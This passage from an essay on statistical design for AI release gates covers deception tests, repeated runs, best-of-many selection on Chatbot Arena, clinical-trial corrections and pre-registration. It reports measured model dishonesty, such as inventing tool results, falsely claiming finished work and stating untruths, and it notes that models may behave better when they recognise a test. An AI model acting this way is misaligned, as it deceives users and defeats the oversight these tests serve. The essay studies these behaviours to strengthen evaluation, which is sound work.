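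Unlimited repetition would therefore have removed only about a quarter of the variance for the median model, narrowing its confidence interval by 14%. The reduction in variance was much smaller than the two thirds in Miller's example because few of these problems were of medium difficulty for a model. Zhou and colleagues also found that counting every run as a separate question, which ignores the relationship between repeated answers to the same question, gave an interval only about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems.

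These figures come from one coding test at a temperature of 0.3, a setting that keeps a model's choice of words fairly predictable. At a higher temperature, more answers would change between runs. An honesty test may also have more questions that the model answers inconsistently, because its prompts deliberately set one motive against another.

A model's total score can stay nearly the same across repeated runs while its results on individual tasks change. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle-physics software, ran its tasks five times on each of ten models. The total scores barely changed, but 49 of the 280 combinations of model and task switched between pass and fail at least once. In *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, 16 of 32 scenarios gave mixed outcomes over five runs of one model. Scores on small tests vary more. *Jais 3* (2026), a report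 on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. But on a benchmark with 100 questions, the standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

Some models' scores also vary much more between runs than others'. *When Elo Lies* (2026) reports ratings from three runs on the same programming-contest problems. MiniMax-M2 was rated 1,832 in the first run and 1,483 in the third, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 29 points. A developer therefore can't use one model's variance to set the margin for another, but Zhou and colleagues found that two or three trial runs are enough to estimate a model's variance roughly.

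Fixing the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, can make a run repeatable. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) points out that commercial services seldom guarantee this. Even where it works, a developer could try several seeds and report the best result, so the rule must also fix the seed before the first run.

### When a developer may discard a run

Some runs should be thrown out because the test itself was faulty. The grading model may stop working halfway through, or an engineer may load the wrong system prompt. xAI's multilingual refusal test clearly had a wrong setting, since it used only English prompts. The FDA's standard works well for these faults. It lets a laboratory invalidate a result only if the laboratory has documented an event in the test that could reasonably have caused that result, so a disappointing score is not enough on its own.

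Zhou and colleagues faced this kind of decision when five requests to one model came back with no response. They dropped that test problem for every model instead of marking it wrong for one. When a model replied without usable code, they counted a failure. The missing responses were a fault in the testing system, while the unusable replies were something the model did. An honesty test needs the same distinction, because an evasive or garbled reply can be part of the behaviour under test.

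A developer should check each run for faults in the same way whether the model passed or failed. Some drug laboratories measure reference solutions at intervals during a test, and if the instrument proves faulty, they set aside all the data from the suspect period. A developer could similarly have its grader score a fixed set of hand-labelled replies before and after each run. If the grader's agreement with the labels falls below a level chosen in advance, the run is void, even if the model passed. The FDA also tells analysts who already expect to invalidate a test not to finish it just to see the result. An engineer who notices a wrong setting should likewise stop the run before anyone computes a score.

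A release gate can therefore allow re-runs without letting the developer repeat the test until the model passes. Before testing begins, the developer lists the faults that would void a run, and somebody who has not seen the score decides whether one occurred. The developer may replace a voided run once, using the same questions and changing nothing except to repair the fault. A failure without a documented fault stands. The developer publishes every run it started and the reason for each voided one, since frequent "errors" would suggest careless testing or excuses. These rules also deal with much of BioPharm International's objection, because the planned number of runs and the margin already allow for chance, and nobody has to invent a cause for an ordinary bad result.

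After rejecting a batch, a drug maker may test it as often as it likes to find out what went wrong, and a developer can do the same with a model that failed. If the developer then retrains the model, the next test is of a different product. Drug makers may also rework a batch, for example by remixing it when the ingredients are unevenly distributed. Wolin accepted occasional reworking, but he warned that a frequent need for it often shows that the manufacturing process is unsound, and casts doubt even on the batches that passed without trouble.

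## Choosing the best of many versions: Meta and Chatbot Arena, 2025

A developer can benefit from luck without testing any model twice. It usually has several versions of a model in development, and it can test each once and release the one with the best score. The best-documented dispute about this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how much people like their replies.

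### Private testing before Llama 4

Visitors to Chatbot Arena type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry method, which estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A model rated 50 points above another should win about 57% of their contests.

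Developers could also enter unreleased models under code names. LMArena gave them the results privately and published scores only for models that became public. To find out how much developers used this option, Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) collected 5,864 contests from January to March 2025 with a script that asked the models who they were. Models under 27 code names, such as "kronus" and "gaia", answered that they came from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models. Google had ten, and Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that can read images.

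The count is based on the models' replies about their origin, which can be wrong, and for a few code names there was only one reply. The count may also be too low, because 14 more private models produced no usable reply. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, which is the larger gap in the evidence. The 27 code names show that Meta could have picked a version that scored well by luck, but not that it did or how much it gained.

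Meta entered a version in Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced, Chatbot Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its listed Llama 4 Maverick was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". This problem is separate from luck, and it also applies to release gates, since users learn nothing from a pass if the model they get is not the one that was tested.

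### How much the best version gained

Singh and colleagues estimated the gain by simulation. When a developer tested 20 versions of differing quality and kept the best, its score was about 50 points higher than with a single entry. (A summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions, which does not fit this result.)

They also ran a live test in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

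LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the error ranges of the identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. If these are 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this does not refute Singh and colleagues' argument that a developer can publish the higher of two scores that differ only by chance. One pair of copies illustrates this but is not enough to measure the average gain.

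LMArena and Singh and colleagues disagree less about the gain from chance than their rhetoric suggests. LMArena estimates that a developer gains about 11 points by chance after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for 50 identical versions. It multiplies the standard error by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of versions, and this approximation is too high for small N. The exact average gain for normally distributed errors is about 14 points.

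The larger simulated gains come from versions that differ in quality. Singh and colleagues also call this selection bias, and note that it remains even with unlimited votes. LMArena replies that any sizeable gain must then come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. I think LMArena is right that this part of the gain is not a measurement error. Singh and colleagues' complaint about the ranking is still fair, because a rival that enters one version can't pick the best of several. A release gate compares a model with a fixed number, so fairness between rivals matters less, and the main concern is how much of a low score is due to luck.

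### What the operators changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena did neither, but promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 votes cast after its release.

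Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published in September, the score of any model tested privately before release is "preliminary" until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify how many are enough. The 30 April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) keeps the rule. Developers may still test as many versions as the system can handle, and Arena still gives them the results privately, so readers can't tell how many versions a developer tested to get a score. A developer that wants a score listed before the public release must now confirm in writing that it will release the identical model.

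New votes remove the luck completely only if they replace the old ones. If Arena combined 3,000 votes from the private test with 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the original luck would remain in the score. Arena does not say in its policy whether it drops the old votes.

The same issue may soon affect honesty scores. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index that counts "deceptive completion" among the failures of AI agents, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

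### The lowest of 27 readings

On a deception test, the developer looks for the lowest reading. Suppose the developer tests k candidates with the same true deception rate and independent measurement errors. If F(x) is the probability that a single reading is at or below x, then all k readings are above x with probability (1 − F(x))^k. This probability shrinks as k grows, so the lowest reading tends to fall further below the true rate.

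If the errors are normally distributed, the lowest of 27 readings is on average 2.0 standard errors too low, which is about 3.2 percentage points on a test of 1,000 questions.

| Candidates tested | How far the lowest reading is below the true rate, on average | Chance that at least one reads below 50% if all have a true rate of 53% | Chance that at least one reads 47.3% or lower if all have a true rate of 50% |
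|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 3% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.8 points | 13% | 21% |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 24% | 38% |
| 27 | 3.2 points | 52% | 73% |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 93% | 99% |

A candidate with a true rate of 53% should fail, and a single one nearly always does. If the developer tests 27 such candidates, however, there is about an even chance that at least one passes a 50% cutoff with no margin. Adding the margin from the first section lowers that chance to about 0.5%. The margin is not enough for candidates right at the cutoff, where the developer meant to accept a 5% risk of a false pass but faces a 73% risk across all 27, as the last column shows.

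The same applies to Grok 4.1 Thinking's 49%. If that had been the lowest of ten readings from equally honest versions (there is no evidence that it was), their true rate would more likely be around 51.4%.

A new test tends to undo the effect. If the developer gives the winner among the 27 candidates another 1,000 questions, its expected reading is 53% again, even though the model is no less honest than before. The developer chose it for its low first reading, which was partly luck, and that luck does not carry over to new questions. Statisticians call this regression toward the mean.

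### What makes the effect smaller or larger

The figures in the table assume independent errors, but a developer normally gives all its candidates the same questions. If few of those questions happen to tempt this kind of model to lie, all the readings will be too low, and the gaps between them will be smaller.

Suppose the 27 candidates are near-copies that give the same fixed answers to 80% of the questions and lie half the time on the rest, like the model in the example on re-runs. Only the random fifth of the answers separates their readings. The lowest reading is then on average 1.4 points too low instead of 3.2, and the chance that at least one candidate with a true rate of 53% passes falls from 52% to about 13%. Candidates with different training will lie on partly different questions, so most real cases should fall somewhere in between. (Researchers have measured this kind of similarity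 on ImageNet, a test of image recognition discussed later.)

Sharing the questions has a cost, however. As with re-runs of one model, any luck in the list itself stays in the winner's reading.

The effect grows with the number of things a developer can vary. Ten checkpoints (saved states of a model during training), five system prompts and four settings for the randomness of its replies make 200 combinations. If the errors are independent, the lowest of 200 readings would be about 4.3 points too low. That is only about a point more than for 27 readings, because each additional reading adds less than the one before. Shortening the test increases the error more. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the standard error is five points, and the lowest of 27 readings is about ten points too low.

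A developer may make this choice without noticing. An engineer who tries several system prompts and keeps the one with the lowest dishonesty rate has tested several candidates, even if the model never changed.

### Luck and real differences

Choosing among versions is also a legitimate way to find a more honest model. Some system prompts probably make a model lie less, and a developer would be foolish to ignore a test that identifies them.

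The more the candidates' true rates differ, the more of the winner's apparent advantage is real. If those rates are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the test's standard error is e, on average s²/(s² + e²) of the advantage is real and the rest is luck. The table applies this to 27 candidates whose true rates average 53%, again with independent errors on 1,000 questions.

| Standard deviation of the candidates' true rates | Winner's average reading | Winner's average true rate |
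|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 49.8% | 53.0% |
| 1.6 points | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| 3 points | 46.2% | 47.7% |

In the second case, the developer has found a model that is more honest than most of its candidates but should still fail. In the third, the developer has found a model that should pass, although its reading makes it look 1.5 points better than it is. The winner's reading is below 50% in all three cases, so the developer cannot tell from that reading alone which case it is in. The spread among all 27 readings can roughly indicate which, because differences much larger than chance would produce suggest that the models really differ. This is a good reason to keep and publish the losing readings too.

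Even a version that really is better at the kind of question on the test may not be more honest elsewhere, just as a model customised for Arena's voters may not be better at other work.

### When a lucky version becomes the baseline

Developers usually keep the best version, build new ones from it and choose again, so an error in one round can affect the next. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes this problem in a system that improves the recommendations in a gaming app run by the Chinese company NetEase. Language models propose changes to the recommendation software and write the code. A separate program tests each change and adds it to the working version if the score improves by more than a set threshold and no protected measure gets too much worse. Later changes have to improve on the updated version.

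Zhang and colleagues call the danger a "KEEP ratchet", after the system's command for accepting a change. The system had an optional check that raised the threshold if scores varied a lot between runs, but the check was off in the period they examined. One lucky run could therefore change the working version without a second run to confirm it. Over 1,586 completed tests, the system accepted about 4% of the changes in one part of the app and 5% in another. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat enough tests under the same conditions to tell how many of those were mistakes, so their evidence shows that the mechanism exists but not how much harm it did.

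The same thing could happen in honesty training. Suppose a developer makes five new versions in each of ten rounds, and none of its changes has any effect. It records the lowest dishonesty rate measured so far and accepts any version that beats it. If the test errors are independent, the record after 50 tests will be on average about 3.6 points below the true rate. A chart of the record would look like progress, because a record can only improve. If the next version's true rate is two points lower, its measured rate will usually still be above the record, and the developer will reject it.

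Accepting a change that makes the model slightly less honest is worse, because the change carries over to every later version. Retesting can correct the recorded score, but to repair the model the developer has to go back to an earlier version, which is possible only if it kept one. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a test before making a change permanent, and rejecting the change if nobody has measured how much the scores vary. They have not yet tested these safeguards.

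### Choosing on one set and testing on another

A developer can compare as many candidates as it likes and still get a sound pass if it uses one set of questions to choose a model and another for the release gate. After choosing, it fixes the model, system prompt and settings that users will get, then tests that version once on the second set. Any luck that helped the model win on the first set doesn't affect its score on the second, provided the second set's questions are new and drawn independently from the same population.

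For the 27 candidates with a true rate of 53%, this reduces the chance of passing a bare cutoff from 52% to about 3%. For candidates at exactly 50%, the margin again limits the risk to 5%. The developer doesn't need to know how many candidates it tried or how similar they were, which would be hard to establish after months of informal experiments.

Choosing a version on one set of questions and testing it on another requires more questions. A developer that splits 1,000 questions in half needs a wider margin, because with 500 questions a model must score about 46.2% or lower to pass a 50% cutoff. The choice of version also becomes less reliable. Writing new questions for the second set is usually better, and the first set can then be a public benchmark such as MASK.

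If the chosen model fails on the second set, the developer may want to try the runner-up on the same questions. The developer would then be using the second set to choose a model, as it did the first. To test the next candidate, it needs either new questions or a stricter margin, set in advance, that allows for more than one attempt.

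## Clinical trials: pre-registration and corrections for repeated looks

In the 1960s and 1970s, medical statisticians worked out how much stricter a test has to be if researchers want more than one chance to pass it. Researchers have to check results before a trial ends for ethical reasons. If one of two cancer treatments proves clearly better halfway through, doctors should stop giving patients the other one. But every check gives a useless drug another chance to seem effective by luck.

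A release gate can use the same mathematics. A drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does nothing, and the drug succeeds only if the results would be very unlikely if that were true. A gate that puts the burden of proof on the developer starts from the assumption that the model is too dishonest. A pass rejects that assumption, so a false pass corresponds to a false positive in a trial.

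### How quickly the error grows

Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe studied repeated tests on accumulating data in 1969. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) reports that McPherson later reduced the problem to two simple tables for doctors. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives similar figures for two equally good treatments. If researchers test for a difference at the 5% level at each look, the chance of at least one false positive is 8% with two looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten, 53% with 1,000 and 100% with endless looks.

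Five tests on entirely separate data would give 23%. The figure for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

Few researchers corrected for this at the time. Pocock surveyed 40 cancer trials and found that researchers had looked at the results early in 33 of them. Researchers from 38 of the trials answered a question about stopping rules, and 22 of those trials had none.

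*A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* describes researchers who add participants after a disappointing result and test again, often believing that a larger sample can only make the study better. A developer whose model narrowly fails on 1,000 questions might add 500 more for the same reason, but this gives the model two chances to pass if the developer would have stopped after a pass on the first 1,000.

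### Bonferroni and Holm

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five tests and a 5% overall limit, each test has a 1% limit. The chance of at least one false pass is then at most 5%, however closely the tests are related.

For a 50% cutoff and 1,000 questions, this lowers the pass mark from 47.3% to 46.2%. For the 27 candidate models in the previous section, it lowers the mark to 45.3%, and the risk of a false pass falls from 73% to below 5%. The stricter mark also fails more good models. A model with a true rate of 45% passes a single test 93% of the time when the mark is 47.3%, but only 59% of the time when it is 45.3%.

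Sture Holm's method gives the same protection and never clears fewer models. The developer ranks the results from best to worst and compares the best with a 1% standard (5% divided by five), the next with 1.25% (5% divided by four), and so on. The process stops at the first failure. On a 1,000-question test, the five pass marks are 46.2%, 46.4%, 46.5%, 46.8% and 47.3%.

Suppose five models score 45.9%, 46.3%, 46.5%, 47.0% and 49.0%. Bonferroni clears only the first, while Holm clears the first three and stops at the fourth, whose score is above the 46.8% cutoff for that step. Holm therefore helps a developer that wants to release several models. For a developer that wants to release only the best one, the two methods are equivalent, because the best result must meet the 1% standard in both.

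### Planned early looks

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary for repeated looks at one growing set of data. Pocock calculated that using a 1.58% cutoff at each of five looks keeps the overall chance of a false positive at 5%. He applied this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. By the fifth look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good, was about 4%. That would have been significant in a trial with one planned look, but it was above the 1.58% cutoff, and Pocock called the result "interesting but inconclusive".

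In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a different schedule that demands very strong evidence at first and less later. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives both formulas. Pocock's rule requires the result to be the same number of standard errors from the limit at every look. The O'Brien–Fleming rule sets that number by dividing a constant by the square root of the amount of data collected so far.

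The table applies both rules to a gate with a 50% cutoff. The tester checks the score after every 200 new questions, and the model passes at the first check where it meets the mark. Each cell gives the most lies the model can tell and still pass.

| Questions so far | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87 (43.5%) | 84 (42.0%) | 71 (35.5%) |
| 400 | 183 (45.8%) | 178 (44.5%) | 171 (42.8%) |
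| 600 | 279 (46.5%) | 273 (45.5%) | 271 (45.2%) |
| 800 | 376 (47.0%) | 369 (46.1%) | 371 (46.4%) |
| 1,000 | 473 (47.3%) | 465 (46.5%) | 471 (47.1%) |
| Overall chance of a false pass if the true rate is 50% | about 12% | at most 5% | at most 5% |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming rule in this example, a model passes at any look if it has told at least 29 fewer lies than half the number of questions asked so far. The final cutoff is only two lies stricter than in a test with no early looks. Pocock's rule has a stricter final cutoff but lets good models pass sooner. A model with a true lie rate of 40% would pass at the first look 74% of the time under Pocock's rule and 11% under O'Brien–Fleming.

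Looking at results early helps an AI developer less than a hospital, because test questions cost little to run and no patients are waiting for the result. It is still useful when experts have to check replies by hand. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, which covers yes-or-no data of the kind produced by an honesty test that counts lies, reports that one early look under the O'Brien–Fleming rule raises the maximum sample from 500 per group to between 502 and 519.

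Pocock also advised some secrecy about interim results, because doctors who see a promising difference may treat later patients differently. In a release gate, the tester could withhold the running total from the engineers. If the engineers saw it and adjusted the system prompt, the first 200 answers and the last 200 would come from different versions of the product.

### Looks that nobody planned

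Pocock's rule requires researchers to fix the number of looks in advance. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement with alpha spending, in which researchers choose a function that sets how much of the total permitted error they may have used by each stage. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that they can then change the number and timing of the looks during the trial, provided they specified the function beforehand.

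Suppose a developer divides a 5% error budget in proportion to the number of questions asked, then needs an unplanned look after 300 of 1,000 questions. It may use 1.5% for that look, which sets the pass mark at 130 lies, or 43.3%. The remaining 3.5% sets the final pass mark at about 47.1%. The reason for the extra look must be unrelated to the score. Looking early because the model seems to be doing well would let the results determine the schedule.

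Gluud and Thorlund date the first American and European regulatory guidance endorsing these methods to 1998. In *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, Bretz, Rantell and Koch quote a draft international guideline, which states that most trials that change partway through need special methods to control false positives.

E-values go further and let the tester check the results after every question and stop at any time, for any reason. An e-value is a score that is never negative and whose expected value is at most 1 if the model is too dishonest. The tester can build one from a sequence of bets, starting with a stake of 1 and multiplying it by 1.1 after each honest answer and by 0.9 after each lie. If the model lies 50% of the time, the stake stays the same on average, and if it lies more often, the stake shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the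 stake for a model that is too dishonest has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can pass the model as soon as that happens and keep the risk of a false pass to 5% or less.

The stake takes about 600 questions on average to reach 20 for a model with a true lying rate of 45%, and about 200 for one with a rate of 40%. Allowing repeated looks makes the threshold stricter at any given point. After exactly 1,000 questions, the stake reaches 20 only if the model has lied at most 460 times, compared with 473 for a single planned test.

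These bets are closely related to a test the statistician Abraham Wald developed to check wartime production. According to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, Wald's test never became common in medicine, possibly because it can continue forever when the truth lies between the two possibilities it compares. The bets have a similar weakness. A model with a true rate of 48% should pass, but its stake tends to shrink. Only about one in four such models would reach a stake of 20 within 1,000 questions, and nearly half never would. A different pair of multipliers would work better for such a model, but the tester has to choose them before seeing the answers they apply to.

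Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, instead require a result to be significant at several looks, which allows a less strict standard at each one. With ten looks at a 2.5% standard, a model at the cutoff would meet the standard 0.25 times on average, so the chance that it does so five or more times is at most 0.25/5, or 5%. For the same 5% limit, Bonferroni would require one result at the 0.5% level.

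All these methods need new questions at each stage, an unchanged model and a complete count of earlier results. A tester who loses most of the stake and starts again from 1 breaks the guarantee, just as a drug maker does by retesting until a batch passes.

### Passing every test or passing one

A developer may test for several kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about facts, inventing sources and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Whether it needs a correction depends on how it combines the results.

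If the model has to pass every test, the developer needs no correction against false passes, because a model that is too dishonest in even one respect has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that respect. In draft guidance on trials that measure several outcomes, the FDA says the error rate does not rise when a trial must show a benefit on every main outcome.

Requiring a model to pass every test makes the gate much more likely to block a sound model. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, the model passes them all with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the gate blocks it 64% of the time.

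When a model must pass two tests, loosening each one controls the overall risk only for models that are bad at both. A model at the cutoff on two independent tests passes both only 0.25% of the time, so the developer could let each test pass such a model 22% of the time and still have an overall risk of 5%. But a model that reports facts honestly and lies about its own work would then have a 22% chance of a false pass.

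When one pass out of several attempts is enough, a correction is essential because each attempt adds to the risk of a false pass. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports in its account of *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that the FDA usually limits the chance of a false claim of benefit to 2.5%. A drug company that may choose the best of several outcomes has to keep the combined chance across all of them within that limit.

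A strict rule of the first kind pushes people towards the second. Engineers who see the gate block good models most of the time will learn to treat a failure as a false alarm and will think it reasonable to rerun the failed test. The table shows the effect for 20 tests, assuming independent results and new questions for each run.

| Rule | Chance that the gate blocks a sound model | Chance that a model exactly at one cutoff passes that test |
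|---|---|---|
| Pass all 20 tests, one run each | 64% | 5% |
| One re-run of any failed test | 5% | 10% |
| Up to three re-runs of any failed test | about 0.01% | 19% |
| Pass all 20 tests, one run each, with nearly twice as many questions | 5% | 5% |

A single re-run almost eliminates false alarms, but it doubles the risk that the test was meant to limit. Longer tests reduce false alarms without increasing that risk. With a 50% cutoff, a test needs about 1,080 questions to limit false alarms to 5% for a model with a true rate of 45%, and about 1,970 to limit them to 0.25%. A developer that prefers short tests can plan the second run in advance and make both runs stricter.

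### Does registration change results?

All these corrections depend on knowing how many tests a developer planned and what would have counted as success. Medical researchers provide this information through pre-registration, publishing their plan before they know the results.

The most striking evidence for pre-registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 on. None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, while all of the later ones had done so on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare their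 main outcome.

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the main outcome. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that if the researchers could have picked the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been much the same as before 2000.

But the comparison cannot separate registration from everything else that changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline. They found little support for some other explanations. Tougher comparisons do not account for the drop, for example, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. However, better routine care could have left less room for new drugs to help, and the institute had become more involved in designing its trials. Several of the registered trials also began in the early 1990s, before the 1997 law that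 led to ClinicalTrials.gov, so they can only have registered partway through.

Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the plan with the published report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015. In 58 of them (87%), the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones without explanation. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without disclosing that these were new.

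Goldacre and colleagues counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the researchers declared the change. They did not try to show that the switches made any drug look better than it was. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter, even though all five journals had endorsed the reporting standard that the trial reports had not met.

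A developer's registered plan would face the same problem. Someone outside the company would have to compare it with the model card, and the company would have to respond when the plan and the card differed.

### What a deception gate has to register

xAI's rule specified a benchmark and a cutoff and left nearly everything else open. A full registration would fix the following before the first question:

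- The exact model version and every mode on sale. The developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them.
- The system prompt, word for word.
- The sampling settings, including the temperature, the number of answers per question and any limit on reasoning.
- The grader, with its instructions and its treatment of evasive replies and role-play.
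- The question set. If the questions have to stay secret, the developer can publish their number, their source and a fingerprint of the file.
- The cutoff, with a reason for choosing it.
- The margin, including any allowance for questions that come in families.
- The number of attempts and early looks, the correction for them, and the faults that void a run.
- The action on failure. The plan should say whether the developer will shelve the model, retrain it or restrict its use, and which new test a retrained model must pass.

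The last item is easy to leave out because developers may not expect to need it. But if a developer decides what a failure means only after seeing one, it will already know how much a delay would cost, and that could influence its decision.

The plan should also allow for amendments, since testers often discover problems late. An amendment does no statistical harm if the people who write it have not seen the results it affects. The developer should publish the old version next to the new one, with the date and reason for the change.

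### A registered forecast of GPT-5.4's behaviour

OpenAI researchers registered a study of this kind in 2026, although it tested a forecasting method and not a release gate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how often a new model would misbehave once people were using it. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies was the forecast.

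For GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses:

1. The forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming that each rate would stay where it was for the previous model, GPT-5.2.
2. They would be more accurate than forecasts based on "Challenging Prompts", a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. This comparison covered the nine categories for which OpenAI had such prompts.
3. No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

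The researchers tested the forecasts on about 700,000 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. For the first two hypotheses, they scored each forecast by how unlikely the real counts were under that forecast. If two methods were equally good, each category would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 512 possible patterns of winners. The p-value is the share of those patterns that favour the new method at least as strongly as the observed pattern did.

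Williams and colleagues used a Bonferroni correction for the third hypothesis. They assumed that at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour would appear and that their audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times. They divided a 5% error rate by ten, allowing a 0.5% chance of missing each kind. The chance of seeing fewer than ten cases is that low when a behaviour occurs about 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000, a rate of 0.003%.

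The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After looking, the team found two errors in the figures it had registered for the rival methods, and correcting them made the new method look worse.

The first hypothesis failed at every stage, with a final p-value of 66%. For the second, the p-value was 13% with the March forecasts, 0.6% with the April forecasts and 4.7% after the corrections. Williams and colleagues write that the 4.7% should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. It would also fail a Holm correction across the first two hypotheses, which requires the smaller p-value to be 2.5% or less. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the third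 hypothesis predicted, but that result depends on the assumption that the audit detects any kind that occurs ten times.

Several of the categories concern honesty. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not done | 256 | 281 | 259 |
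| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which a forecast based on the old model would have missed. But it predicted that fabricated facts would fall when they rose, and its forecast for the calculator trick was 21 times too low. If a gate relied on these forecasts, a margin based on the number of conversations could not cover errors this large. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not remove.

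The simulation does have an advantage over a test such as MASK, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test would have less opportunity to do so. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from tests or ordinary use, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every group of conventional tests as tests. It gave that label to only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

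Outsiders cannot repeat the main study because the conversations are private. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with about 1.8 for those based on OpenAI's own data. An outside tester could therefore use public data to roughly check a developer's forecast, but not precisely enough to enforce a cutoff when a model is close to it.

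## Protecting a held-out set: the reusable holdout and the Ladder

A developer whose model fails on a held-out set will probably change the model and want to test it again. Writing and checking 1,000 new questions takes time, so it is quicker to reuse the same set.

Corrections such as Bonferroni's account for many tests, but they assume that the candidates do not depend on the test questions. A developer that changes its model because of an earlier result breaks this assumption, even if nobody at the company has read any of the questions. The field that studies this problem is called adaptive data analysis. Its best-known proposal comes from *The Reusable Holdout*, a 2015 article in *Science* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues.

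### Finding a pattern in random data

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a companion paper by the same six researchers, describes an experiment on random data. The researchers generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random numbers (the attributes) and a randomly chosen label of +1 or −1, and split the records evenly into a training set and a held-out set. The attributes contain no information about the labels, so no method can predict more than 50% of new labels correctly in the long run.

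The analyst in the experiment follows a common routine:

1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label in the training set.
2. Check each correlation on the held-out set. Keep the attribute if both correlations have the same sign and are at least one standard deviation from zero.
3. Take the 500 remaining attributes with the strongest training correlations, add them up with the matching signs, and predict the label from the sign of the total.
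4. Measure the accuracy of these predictions on the held-out set.

Over 100 repetitions, accuracy averaged above 63% on both the training and held-out sets, but about 50% on new records.

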